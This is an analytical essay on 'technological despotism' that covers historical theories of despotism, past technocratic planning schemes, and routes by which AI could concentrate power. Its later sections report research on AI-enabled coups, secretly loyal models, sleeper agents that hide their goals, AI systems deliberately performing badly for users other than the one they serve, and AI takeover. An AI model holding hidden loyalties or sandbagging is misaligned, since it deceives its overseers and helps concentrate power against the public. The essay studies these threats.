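# Technological despotism as a model of governance

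## What technological despotism means

Technological despotism is a form of rule in which one authority uses advanced technology to direct all other agents, human and artificial, and answers to none of them. No state has ever been fully ruled this way. Past despots ruled through soldiers, tax collectors, clerks and informers, any of whom could disobey. Artificial intelligence (AI) might one day do their work, and a ruler who no longer needs people to carry out orders may have little reason to listen to them.

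The model has three conditions. Single command means that one person, group or machine has the final word, and nobody else can issue a competing order. Full reach means that this authority can direct any person and any AI system in its domain whenever it chooses, though it need not direct all of them all the time. Unaccountability means that no court, electorate, army or creditor can remove the authority, punish it or force it to change course. Whoever meets all three conditions is the central authority. The complete model is an idealization that nothing real matches, but because each condition comes in degrees, one can say how far a given government falls short, and on which condition.

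"Technological despotism" is a descriptive label that no founding text appears to have defined, and several better-known terms overlap with it. The most common is "digital authoritarianism", which *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes as the use of technology for authoritarian practices under any type of regime, including elected governments. Florence G'sell's chapter *Digital Authoritarianism* (2025) uses "algorithmic despotism" in its subtitle and identifies information control, mass surveillance and an isolated internet as the main pillars of the practice in China and Russia. Democracy Digest's *Decoding digital authoritarianism* reports a warning by the scholar Morshed Mannan that the "network state", a project for new political communities organised online, could produce "technocratic despotism" behind an appearance of near-limitless choice. Coeckelbergh's *Technofascism*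 (2026) compares present-day digital control with historical fascism.

Most of these labels describe practices or tendencies in existing societies. Technological despotism describes a structure of command and does not depend on anyone's motives, so a central authority could mean well and still satisfy all three conditions. Whether motives matter is disputed for the related term "digital authoritarianism". In *Defining Digital Authoritarianism*, Pearson (2024) observes that existing definitions presuppose a repressive agent who deliberately exploits digital technology, and he argues that such definitions are untenable.

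In an older version of the idea, technology itself is the tyrant. According to the American Philosophical Association's blog (Blog of the APA, 2026), some of the most influential political thinkers of the Cold War believed that the rivalry between the two blocs hid technology's progress toward triumph over human beings. The post adds that their prediction failed, since politics has not given way to totalitarianism. In the model of technological despotism, technology is instead an instrument, and what matters is always who controls it.

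### The older idea of despotism

The Greek word *despotes* meant the master of a household and its slaves. Binoche's *Despotism* credits Montesquieu with turning that domestic relation into a concept of government. Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) distinguishes republics, monarchies and despotisms. A monarch governs alone but by fixed and established laws, while in a despotism "a single person directs everything by his own will and caprice".

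Fear holds a despotic state together, and Binoche attributes the strength of that fear to subjects' inability to predict where the ruler will use force. Montesquieu's remedy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Baron de Montesquieu, Charles-Louis de Secondat*, was to give legislative, executive and judicial power to different bodies and to bind all of them by law. Binoche writes that Montesquieu also valued banks, churches, the rights of lords and even the sale of public offices because they could obstruct a despot.

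Binoche notes that Jean Chardin, a seventeenth-century traveller whose reports Montesquieu used, had described a "despotic and arbitrary power" that could follow reason as easily as whim. Such a ruler could reward and punish promptly, with no self-interested faction able to stop him. Montesquieu's despot followed only whim, and Voltaire and other critics replied that he had merely given the abuse of monarchy a new name. Chardin's version is the better guide to technological despotism, because a machine that applied the same rule to everyone, every time, would not be capricious, but nobody could hold it to account.

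Alexis de Tocqueville, a French writer who had travelled in the United States, expected the despotism that threatened democratic nations to involve almost no terror. In an 1840 passage of *Democracy in America*, reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Tocqueville warns how administrative despotism might come to a democracy like America*, he described "an immense and tutelary power" that covers society with small, uniform rules that even the most original minds cannot break through. A companion extract, Liberty Fund's *Tocqueville on the form of despotism the government would assume*, adds that this despotism would be relatively mild and keep some outward forms of liberty, while the people behaved like timid animals and the government like their shepherd.

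In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred a world of separate states, despite the danger of war, to a single universal monarchy. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that the result is a "soulless despotism" that destroys the seeds of good and finally collapses into anarchy.

Kant's prediction of collapse rests on a claim about administration over long distances. Montesquieu made the related observation that a despot who wants to enjoy his power has to hand it to a vizier, who hands it to officers. In Binoche's account, the despot ends up as little more than a name in which others govern. Both men were describing the limits of rule through human subordinates. Whether those limits would still apply if AI systems replaced the subordinates depends on what the systems can do.

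### The technology behind the model

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, with limited supervision. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast quantities of text to produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The system plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. Software called a harness translates the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. The harness can also contain checkpoints where the agent must wait for approval, so whoever controls the harness decides whose approval the agent needs.

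Reid and colleagues reported to the Australian government on 10 August 2026 that organisations were already using agents to process documents, answer customers, search internal knowledge bases and write code for software in live use. Some agents had begun to deal with unknown counterparties on the open internet. Agents' abilities had grown rapidly since late 2024, especially in software engineering, where a computer can check the output and errors surface quickly. They struggled most in fields without quick checks, such as law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the work, and long-range planning, where early mistakes compound. Much of governing looks more like law and long-range planning than software engineering. The skills a central authority would most need from its agents were therefore among the weaker ones in August 2026, but agents were improving too quickly for anyone to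 rely on that weakness lasting.

Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue its intended goals. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reports the argument that giving AI systems desirable goals requires solving technical problems that are still open. But this definition of alignment does not specify whose goals the system should pursue. An army of AI agents that reliably carried out a dictator's goals would be aligned in the narrow technical sense, even though it would be disastrous for nearly everyone else.

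Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. It remains hypothetical, although Bales notes that AI systems already far exceed people in some domains, such as certain games and predicting protein structures. It could arise through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes very fast. Bales describes a technical feedback loop, in which better AI tools help build better AI systems, and an economic one, in which profits pay for research that brings more profit. Diminishing returns could weaken both. Technological despotism requires only AI good enough to watch, administer and enforce without many people's cooperation, which might fall well short of superintelligence.

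### What changes when a condition goes missing

The concept closest to the model is the singleton. Bostrom (2005) uses the term in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The concept is deliberately broad, covering a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, and even a moral code that everyone had reason to adopt and enforce. Bostrom argues that any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races, that a world of many independent powers may fail to solve. A major risk, in his view, is that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation.

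A technological despotism would be a type of singleton if it covered the whole world, but not if it covered a single country, because foreign powers could still threaten it. The two ideas differ mainly in accountability. In Bostrom's democratic world republic, the inhabitants or their elected representatives decide what the singleton does. The republic is supreme because no outside power could overthrow it, but voters can replace anyone who holds office in it. Under technological despotism, the officeholder is supreme. This difference is decisive, but in a world republic that had built the machinery to direct everyone, it would depend entirely on elections and courts. An official who escaped their control would take over that machinery intact.

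Without full reach, technological despotism would be an ordinary dictatorship. A dictator may have no legal rival and answer to no court, but he relies on generals and officials to carry out his orders, and they can stall, steal or plot. Montesquieu's vizier is the standard example. Surveillance cameras and databases let a dictator see more, but he still depends on his subordinates as long as people make the arrests.

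Market dominance by one firm also falls short on reach, though a firm can come close to the model within its own operations. Reid and colleagues use the term "singular governance" for a system in which one organisation governs every AI agent and has unilateral reach over the whole. The firm loses that unilateral control once its agents enter an environment it shares with other organisations, and no central authority governs the open internet. The firm's human staff can resign, courts can fine it, legislatures can break it up, and customers can leave, though with some difficulty. A company that supplied nearly all of the world's AI would have enormous power, but it would still lack full reach and could be held to account, unless governments came to depend on its systems to enforce their own laws.

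If power is not under a single command, the result could be rule by experts. Technocracy is a view about who is qualified to govern, and it is compatible with many separate expert bodies (a central bank, a drug regulator, a court of auditors) that limit one another and that a parliament can dismiss. A much darker possibility is that two or more unaccountable rulers divide the world between them, each with their own AI forces. People inside each territory might be no freer than under one global ruler, but every ruler would face rivals, and defectors would have somewhere to flee.

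### Who could hold command

The central authority could be a human ruler with obedient AI. In this case, the AI systems have been successfully aligned, but with only one person. They need no ambitions of their own, and they carry out the ruler's wishes directly, whether wise or foolish.

A second possibility is a ruling group, such as a junta, a party committee, or the leadership of an AI company. Such a group satisfies single command only if it can settle its disputes and give outsiders one set of orders. Its members may watch and restrain each other, which is a kind of accountability, but the group does not answer to anyone outside it.

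An AI ruler is a system that makes the final decisions itself. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (2019) suggests that the next dictator might be an efficient autonomous system rather than an unpleasant man. The system would mediate every interaction between people, compute scores from the information it gathered, and hand out incentives to steer behaviour towards its goal. The paper's examples of such goals include the harmless-sounding "trust", "honesty" and "transparency". The arrangement is despotic because the people it scores have no say over the goal or the scoring.

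The boundaries between these types can blur. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* points out that even if a superintelligence answered only to itself, a small group of people would have controlled its training. Those people could fix the character of an AI ruler before it took command, and the essay expresses the hope that they would not yet have enough power to escape oversight. Human rulers die and ruling groups split, while an AI ruler might do neither, and its goals might be much harder to discern. In all three cases, though, people outside the circle of command receive orders from rulers who do not have to respond to them.

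Progress in AI does not automatically lead to technological despotism. *All Watched Over* (2026) grants that AI systems will become far more intelligent than people, but denies that people must therefore accept AI dictators, "benevolent or otherwise", or a world in which only governments and a few laboratories have advanced AI. On this view, institutions and legislators can choose how to trade off efficiency, safety and individual autonomy. This does not rule out the choice going badly.

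### What it means to marginalise humanity

Writers who fear AI rule often say that it would "disempower" or "marginalise" humanity, but these words can refer to quite different losses. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes the losses by the kind of power involved. A person has power over others to the extent that he or she can get them to do things they would not otherwise do. Such power can be benign, like that of a good basketball coach over a team that consents to it and gains from it. Bales calls it domination when it is illegitimate. The ability to control people can be enough for domination even if nobody uses it, a point around which Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom.

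Power to act, by contrast, is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, and especially to build a flourishing life. People lose it when they can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or find meaningful things to do, which Bales calls incapacitation. He also describes a species-wide loss, disenfranchisement, in which humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

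Losing influence is a reason to fear for welfare and survival, but it is not the same as losing them. The members of Tocqueville's flock are dominated by their shepherd and shape nothing, but he feeds them and they may live comfortably. A self-governing people can also lose a great deal of welfare in a famine while keeping its vote. Bales observes that extinction would almost certainly bring disenfranchisement, since the dead have no influence. Disenfranchisement would in turn make extinction more likely if the new decision-makers did not care about human flourishing, because many decisions now lie with people who want humanity to continue.

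Bales defines disenfranchisement so that the whims of a single human dictator count as human influence. If one man directed the whole world through obedient machines, humanity as a species would still be steering its civilisation and so would not be disenfranchised under this definition, even though everyone but that man would be. To judge whether technological despotism marginalises humanity, one therefore has to count how many people can still affect what happens to them and to their society. By that measure, a human ruler and an AI ruler may leave almost equally few such people.

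Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extremely strong power. He considers the case for expecting this speculative, and guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably. His argument covers only takeover by AI systems, and he sets aside two other routes to disempowerment that he also thinks deserve reflection. A group of humans could use AI to seize power, even if the AI systems did not seek power themselves. Or the spread of AI could make the world so complex that people struggle to understand and shape it, and they would gradually lose influence without anyone seizing power.

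## Earlier plans for rule by experts and machines

Reformers and officials have several times tried to put a whole economy or society under a single body of experts. This section covers five attempts, from France after the Revolution to Chile in the early 1970s. The Soviet and Chilean attempts relied on computers. None of the five met all three conditions of the model, but they are still the best evidence available on where central command breaks down and how much of the breakdown came from the people who had to carry out the orders.

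### Saint-Simon and the Council of Newton

Henri de Saint-Simon, a French count and social theorist, proposed in 1803 that humanity should pay its best minds directly. In *Letters from an Inhabitant of Geneva to His Contemporaries*, he asked people of every class to subscribe money in honour of Isaac Newton and to nominate three people in each of seven fields, from mathematics to music. The twenty-one with the most votes would share the money, with a new vote every year. He told the poor that this would give the winners "the two great instruments of power: prestige and wealth".

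However, Saint-Simon barred those elected from government posts, because he thought new ideas usually came mixed with harmful errors and an inventor with power would often insist on applying them anyway. He wanted the learned to hold spiritual power and property owners to hold temporal power, while everyone kept the right to elect. He based the authority of scientists on their ability to predict, but conceded that they could predict accurately in very few matters.

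These limits look weaker by the end of the text, where Saint-Simon recounts a dream. God announces that the twenty-one will form a Council of Newton and represent him on earth. Every man must join a division of humanity and subscribe, and others will treat anyone who refuses "as an animal". All men will work under the council's supervision. The yearly elections survive, but they do not bind the founder of the religion, who may preside over every council for life and commands the armies that will impose the faith on Asia and Africa. Saint-Simon says little about how the council would find out what was happening in the workshops it supervised.

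The *Letters* also include a reply in the voice of a friend, which a 2024 translation prints in full. The friend argues that scholars who depend on a government end up serving it. He writes that Cardinal Richelieu founded the first French academy to chain writers to his administration with the hope of medals and armchairs. Yet ten years later Saint-Simon presented the learned priests of ancient Egypt as a stage in the progress of the human mind. He described them as holding absolute power and teaching the people one doctrine while keeping another for themselves.

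Saint-Simon gave industry a larger place in his later writings. According to Catholic Answers' *Saint-Simon and Saint-Simonism*, administrators who direct would replace governors who command, and society would become an industrial association. The slogan that the administration of things should replace the government of persons comes from his disciple Auguste Comte, according to *The Administration of Things*, a history of the phrase, though people often credit it to Saint-Simon. Comte meant that laws discovered by science would replace the arbitrary will of rulers. Friedrich Engels later gave the phrase the more literal meaning of managing goods and production. The French sociologist Raymond Aron objected that administering things cannot be separated from governing persons, since anyone who wants to administer all objects must also control all individuals.

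No state adopted any version of the plan. Saint-Simon died in 1825 amid almost universal indifference, according to *Industrie et régénération sociale* (2016). His followers had more success as individuals. Jean Dautry's edition of Saint-Simon's *Textes choisis* notes that after 1832 they served capitalism as engineers, organisers and financiers.

### Energy accounts for a continent

The American Technocracy movement came much closer to describing a working system. Howard Scott, an engineer in New York, started a survey of North American energy use in 1919 and abandoned it two years later. He returned to the subject in 1932, when the Great Depression had made many people doubt that business and politics could run an economy. The movement proposed that technical experts should govern everything from Panama to the North Pole as one unit, the Technate, with no role for politicians or financiers.

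The experts would get their information from a register, kept day and night, of all the energy the continent converted, all the goods it made and used, and what each individual consumed. They would schedule production and issue every citizen an equal allotment of energy certificates in place of money. People would work from age 25 to 45, four hours a day for four days, followed by three days off. Those who were too young to work, retired or unemployed would still receive their certificates.

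The certificates support Aron's objection well. Each one would have shown the holder's identity, age, sex and occupation, and the purchases made with it. Holders could not have traded the certificates or given them away, and unspent ones would have expired. Scott's followers promised wide freedom of choice in spending them, and nothing suggests they were insincere. But the certificates would have stopped people from buying anonymously, saving, or helping a neighbour who had fallen out with the authorities, as they can with cash. An administration that kept the register could have cut off one person's food without using the police.

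The movement's publicity also described using design instead of law to control behavior. In its example, passengers insist on riding on the dangerous outer platform of a streetcar. Lawmakers can threaten them with fines, but engineers can build a car without a platform, which makes the act impossible, so nobody has to obey an order.

Technocracy was famous for about seven months, from June 1932 to January 1933, when Scott gave a confusing address on national radio. The press ridiculed him. Criticism also came from the experts' own profession, when the American Engineering Council accused the technocrats of using questionable data. Some historians credit Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal with drawing away the movement's supporters. William Akin, a historian of the movement, thinks its real weakness was that its leaders never worked out how they would come to power. They seem to have expected to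 take over when the price system collapsed, which they forecast first for 1937 and then for some time before 1940.

### Planners behind an army

In Manchukuo, the puppet state that Japan ran in north-east China, expert planners did get power. Mimura's *Planning for Empire* studies the "reform bureaucrats", civilian officials who wanted a managerial state and a controlled economy, and calls their programme "techno-fascism". They had given up on free markets and disliked Soviet communism. One of them wrote in the early 1930s that the downfall of the "liberalistic, individualistic, capitalistic world" was unavoidable (quoted in Hoffman, 2011, *Praise, where it’s due, for Japanese fascism*).

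The chain of command in Manchuria was not entirely clear. Planners attached to the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force there, drew up a scheme to make the territory self-sufficient in heavy industry, and the army pressed for a new conglomerate, the Manchurian Industrial Development Company, to carry it out. Naoki Hoshino, a finance ministry official, directed the General Affairs Board from 1936 to 1940, while a Chinese prime minister held the formal title. The planners gathered information without special machinery, relying on reports from companies, officials and soldiers as other governments of the period did. They sent production targets and orders back to industry.

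The reform bureaucrats applied the same approach in Tokyo, where they created agencies that ranked above the ordinary ministries and answered to no electorate. Hoshino took charge of the Planning Board in 1940. But the planners had no political following of their own, and they kept their authority only while the army shared their aims. They could direct factories, but as the war went badly, they could not stop the military from fighting past the point where the economy could support it. Nobusuke Kishi, the best known of the group, left the government in 1944.

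### A network that the ministries did not want

In the early Soviet Union, experts who claimed a right to govern risked execution. The state executed Peter Palchinsky, a leading advocate of a larger role for engineers, in 1929, after he and other critics of the country's industrialisation angered Joseph Stalin. A show trial of other engineers followed in 1930, and the party confined the profession to narrow technical tasks. The ambition for experts to govern returned after Stalin's death in the form of cybernetics, the science of self-governing systems.

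Viktor Glushkov, a cyberneticist in Kiev, became the main promoter of OGAS, the All-State Automated System of Management. According to Graham's review of Benjamin Peters's book *How Not to Network a Nation*, the hope was that linked computers under central control could run a complex economy from offices in Moscow, which people alone could not do. The network would carry economic data to the center and send instructions back. Glushkov thought of it as the nervous system of the nation, which he pictured as "a single incorporated body of workers" (quoted in Mamali, 2017).

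Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, blames the failure of OGAS on infighting and unregulated competition among the institutions that were supposed to cooperate. He rejects the obvious explanation, that Soviet computers were too poor, because the Soviet military had working computer networks. According to a text about the book on the blog CaMP Anthropology, planning had never worked in practice as it did on paper, and the economic ministries were free to defend the arrangements that suited them. The ministries had very little to gain from a network that made those arrangements visible in Moscow. Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation* adds that an institute of mathematical economists, which had also worked on networking, retreated to modelling individual enterprises. By 1989 the OGAS project was over.

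Peters's evidence shows that a one-party dictatorship, with no elections to lose and no free press to face, could not make its own ministries install a system of central control. Working military networks also show that Soviet engineers could connect computers over long distances, but not that those computers could have calculated a good plan for an entire economy, or that factory managers would have given them honest figures.

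### Cybersyn and the autonomy of the factory

Chile's Project Cybersyn used similar ideas for a different political purpose. Salvador Allende, a socialist elected in 1970, was nationalising a large part of industry and needed a way to manage it. Stafford Beer, a British specialist in applying cybernetics to management, guided a Chilean team that built models of the nationalised factories and a network to carry economic data quickly between the government and the factory floor (Medina, 2006, *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*).

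Beer and Glushkov both compared the nation to a body with a brain, according to Peters, whom Kaslov quotes in *That was unexpected*. But Beer's design gave factories a good deal of independence. They sent in production figures by telex, an already old network of teleprinters, and a computer checked the figures for unusual changes. A warning went first to the factory concerned, and it went to the level above only if the factory failed to solve the problem within a set time. Much of the system's output was therefore warnings rather than orders, and the government was supposed to intervene as a last resort.

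This makes Cybersyn a partial counterexample to the idea that a central network must lead to central command. The evidence is thin, though, because Chile never fully implemented the system, according to the publisher's account of Medina's book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). The network's best-known use was also fairly centralised. When truck owners went on strike against Allende in October 1972, the government used the telex machines to find the vehicles still running and direct supplies around the stoppage. The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, and Medina writes in *Project Cybersyn* that the coup also ended the experiment in cybernetic management.

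In *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, Medina later drew lessons from Cybersyn for government by algorithm, arguing that privacy protection prevents abuse and preserves freedom, and that people need to be able to see how the algorithms work. Cybersyn's designers chose to have problems reported to the factory concerned before anyone else. A later government with other aims could have removed that delay and kept the equipment.

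### Why the plans failed

None of the five plans ended for lack of computing power, although some might have later. *The Administration of Things* quotes the French writer Louis de Bonald, who complained in 1810 that governments which regulate everything from one centre are "drowned in details". A running account of every purchase in North America would surely have overwhelmed the clerks of 1933. But the technocrats lost their audience before anybody had to keep one, and the ministries stopped Glushkov before anybody could test whether his network's calculations were any good. These failures don't show whether faster computers would have rescued central planning, because whether a centre can know enough is a separate dispute.

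Opposition did more to defeat these plans, and it came mostly from people who already held some power. Soviet ministries obstructed OGAS, and Chile's generals overthrew the government that Cybersyn served. The technocrats had to compete with an elected president who offered relief without abolishing politics. Saint-Simon met no serious opposition because hardly anybody with power took an interest in his ideas. Ordinary workers were not the decisive obstacle in any of these cases. The Chilean strikers of 1972 were truck owners who opposed Allende's government rather than its use of computers.

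Manchukuo comes closest to a plan that worked as coercion but failed as planning. An occupying army could impose the scheme on people who had never agreed to it, and Japanese control lasted until the empire's defeat in 1945. This shows that planners can hold real power over a population without being good at planning. Manchukuo's economic record is harder to judge. A reviewer on the publisher's page for Mimura's book refers to the "ultimate failure" of techno-fascism, but the war ruined the Japanese economy as a whole, so it is impossible to tell how the planners would have done in peacetime.

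### Which lessons depend on human staff

All five plans needed people to collect the figures and carry out the orders, and those people could refuse, distort or leak. *The Write Stuff*, a Washington Examiner review of a history of paperwork, describes an extreme example from the Terror of the French Revolution, when a clerk named Labussière hid the documents that executions required, soaked them to pulp and threw them into the Seine. If reliable AI agents processed such papers, this protection would disappear, and so would leaks from troubled officials.

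It is less clear how far the lesson of OGAS applies to rule by AI. If AI agents did the work of the ministries, far fewer officials would have comfortable arrangements to defend. But the ministries blocked OGAS before it was built, and a ruler who wants to replace officials with machines would still have to overcome their resistance during the transition, however capable the machines later became. False reporting might also continue after AI replaced human staff. An AI agent that its operator rewards for meeting a production target has the same incentive to exaggerate as a factory manager, unless its alignment is good enough to remove that incentive.

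The Chilean coup was also a refusal by staff, on a large scale, since the soldiers who attacked the presidential palace were supposed to serve the president. An army of obedient machines would not rebel on its own, but whoever gained control of it could still turn it on the government. Manchukuo ended because foreign armies defeated the Japanese empire, not because of disobedience. A despot whose machines never disobeyed could still lose a war.

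Other lessons would still apply if AI replaced every official. Better planning software would not have kept the reform bureaucrats from serving a disastrous war, because the army chose the goals. Saint-Simon's reason for keeping inventors out of office would apply with more force, since obedient machines would put a mistaken idea into practice without the delays that give people time to notice the mistake. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, whom *The Administration of Things* quotes, argued in 1958 that political questions become technical ones, which "experts or machines" can settle, only where people agree on the ends. Replacing officials with AI would not create that agreement, so a central authority would have to impose its own ends or choose among other people's.

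Cybersyn's protection for workers would only partly survive automation. Software can include a rule that lets the factory act first, whether people or machines do the work. But in 1972 the workers also had a safeguard outside the software, because the government needed them to keep producing. In an automated factory they would have only the rule, which the government could change.

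## How one authority could gain command

The American technocrats never worked out how they would come to power. Writers on AI have thought about the question much more, and they describe four main routes. A small group could use AI to seize a state. The organisation with the most advanced AI could end up governing the world. An AI system whose goals conflict with people's could take power from everyone, including its developers. Or people could willingly hand over their decisions, a few at a time, until they could not take them back. None of these has fully happened yet, so the case for each is mostly argument, and each argument depends on one key step.

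### Seizing a state without accomplices

Coups have always needed a lot of cooperation. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, explains why in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds once soldiers expect it to succeed. No soldier wants to be on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. A faction with a tenth of the army can win if the rest believe the fight is already over. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the checks on it one by one. Davidson thinks mature democracies are more vulnerable to this than to a military coup, from which they are fairly safe because their soldiers are loyal to the law and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

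Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that advanced AI could make the accomplices unnecessary. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at work such as developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking computer systems, and they thought AI at the time was still far from this. Machines with singular loyalty, which obey one person above law and office, could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. The report adds two dangers, exclusive access and secret loyalty, that can grow without any public decision to build such machines.

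A small group has exclusive access when it can use much more capable AI than anyone else. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and a government might merge those that remain into one project for security. If AI also takes over AI research, the first developer to automate it could pull far ahead. Access could also narrow within that developer. It would probably withhold its most dangerous capabilities from the public and most of its staff, but its chief executive or a head of state could insist on an exception. Once AI systems did the research, few human researchers would be left who needed access or who might notice what the executives were doing with theirs.

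An AI system has a secret loyalty when it appears to serve its users or the state but really serves somebody else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI developer. If AI systems build their own successors, one compromised generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually to systems that an army buys in good faith. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but Forethought considered the deception of 2025 basic and easy to discover. Nobody knows whether detection will keep up. Auditors could fall behind if their own AI is weaker than the developer's, or if the developer does not let them inspect its training data. Secret loyalties and exclusive access can also reinforce each other. A group with the best AI could hide a loyalty that nobody else can find, and secretly loyal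 systems could give the person they serve exclusive access by deliberately performing badly for everyone else.

Forethought also estimates that such a person might command 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level AI system, the number an AI project could run by 2030. Each copy would work 24 hours a day all year, or 8,760 hours, which is about five times as much as a full-time worker. Together, the copies would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion human workers, on a planet of about 8 billion people.

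The calculation assumes that an AI copy needs no more computation than a human brain does for the same thinking. If a copy needed a hundred times as much, the same computers would support the equivalent of 50 to 500 million workers, still an enormous staff for one person but smaller than the human population. The report's main text claims only that companies could likely afford "millions or billions" of copies. The calculation also covers only thinking, and physical tasks such as guarding a building or assembling a drone would require robots. Forethought cites Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025 and could cost less than $1 after mass production. Building robots that match people at every physical task would still require significant technical progress.

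Davidson doubts that exclusive access to advanced AI would be enough without armed force. He told AXRP that its most obvious use would be advice on placing loyal AI systems in the army and the government. A group that could not do this would have to make its own weapons in automated factories, quickly enough to overpower the state, and he concedes that this relies on "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence. A coup therefore depends most on governments putting AI in control of weapons. Automating part of the army could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the other forces stood aside. But a state that kept human soldiers in charge of most of its weapons would keep much of its current protection against coups.

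Rivals are a more serious obstacle for a company than for a head of state. If two developers trained their AI systems separately, each could check the other's for hidden loyalties, and an army could use both. Someone could also expose a company's plot years later by testing an old copy of its model with better methods. An army's machines would run on hundreds of different AI systems, and a plotter would need control of enough of them while military reviewers looked for such control. A president faces fewer of these problems because he can argue in public that the army's machines should obey their commander-in-chief, and nobody outside the government chooses the software for its weapons.

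Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent when AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked him for an estimate, and called the figure "very made up". He assumed about two doubtful steps, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the scheme then working, and gave each a 40 per cent chance. Multiplying these gives 16 per cent, and he added that the company and government versions should perhaps count separately, which would raise the total. Readers can infer little from the figure beyond his view that the risk is not negligible. He thought an executive coup more likely in China and Russia, where the leadership has already taken half or more of the necessary steps. That judgment seems sound, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence, because an established autocrat only has to automate forces that already obey him.

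### The leading project as a world government

A developer might also gain supreme power by outgrowing every government, without attacking any of them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, considers what would happen if one project built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly as capable as skilled people at most mental work, well before anyone else.

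Whoever builds AGI has to choose whose goals it should pursue. Developers record this choice in a model specification, which states how the system should behave and whom it should obey. No specification covers every case, so somebody must decide the remaining cases and be able to amend the document. The obvious candidate for both jobs is the project's governing board. The board would then have the final say over how its AI systems behave, and over the behavior of their successors, which those systems would build.

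With ordinary software, this would mean controlling a product. But if an intelligence explosion quickly turned AGI into superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other assets large enough to permit complete world domination. Forethought suggests that the project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise its own army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The project could still hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to. Forethought calls these possibilities speculative.

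Such a government need not be despotic. A board that answered to many elected governments would resemble Bostrom's democratic world republic more than a tyranny. A private company's AI would, by default, follow either the chief executive or the company's own governance rules. Forethought warns that even if the AI followed the rules, the chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it once the AI was powerful enough. If he did neither, the largest shareholders would still govern everybody else.

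This route depends above all on how fast AI progress becomes and whether it stays fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once AI does as much of the world's research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has, and a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Effective computation for AI had been growing more than tenfold a year, because developers were using about 4.5 times as much computation in their largest training runs each year and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Improvements added after training contributed perhaps another factor of three, by an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic. If technological progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress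 at the old speed.

However, the paper expects progress to be uneven, fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science and slower where researchers need expensive or lengthy experiments, as in drug development and particle physics. Much of what world domination requires looks more like the slow fields. A project can design a weapon in simulation, but it still has to obtain materials, build factories and test the result, all of which takes time and gives other people a chance to notice. Superintelligent planners would surely shorten the work, but nobody knows by how much, and the argument holds only if they would shorten it a great deal.

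Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its own state would probably stop it. The state starts with much greater military and police power. It can watch the company and, once the company looks too powerful, seize control of it or threaten to. This argument is strong as long as the state's power does not depend on the company. If the army already ran on the company's AI, and that AI was secretly loyal to the chief executive, it might not carry out an order to seize the company.

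A project run by a government would not face that check, but other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts it needs to make computer chips, unless it shared its model weights, the numbers that encode a trained AI system. Such threats would be less likely to work against a coalition of governments that controlled the whole chip supply chain. They would have to come in time, and a project that hid its progress might already be too far ahead to deter when its rivals understood what it had. Deterrence could also go badly wrong. Forethought expects that countries left out of the project might steal the weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or launch military strikes. A war that began this way could well prevent a world government, but it would do terrible harm.

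### No single American project by late 2026

A national project would remove the leading developer's domestic rivals in one step. By April 2025, a congressional commission was among those calling for an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, according to Forethought's coup report. The closest the government has come to this was on 4 October 2026, when President Donald Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. The body is less ambitious than its name suggests. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* explains that five days earlier Trump had told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for artificial intelligence in general.

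Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its other leaders, who report to the president and his chief of staff. They have 120 days to deliver a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do about them. The force's charter also calls for ways to improve the response to hacks and other incidents, but only under existing legal authorities. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the force will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It will not be an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and Eastern Eye reports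 that the administration does not present it as a conventional regulator.

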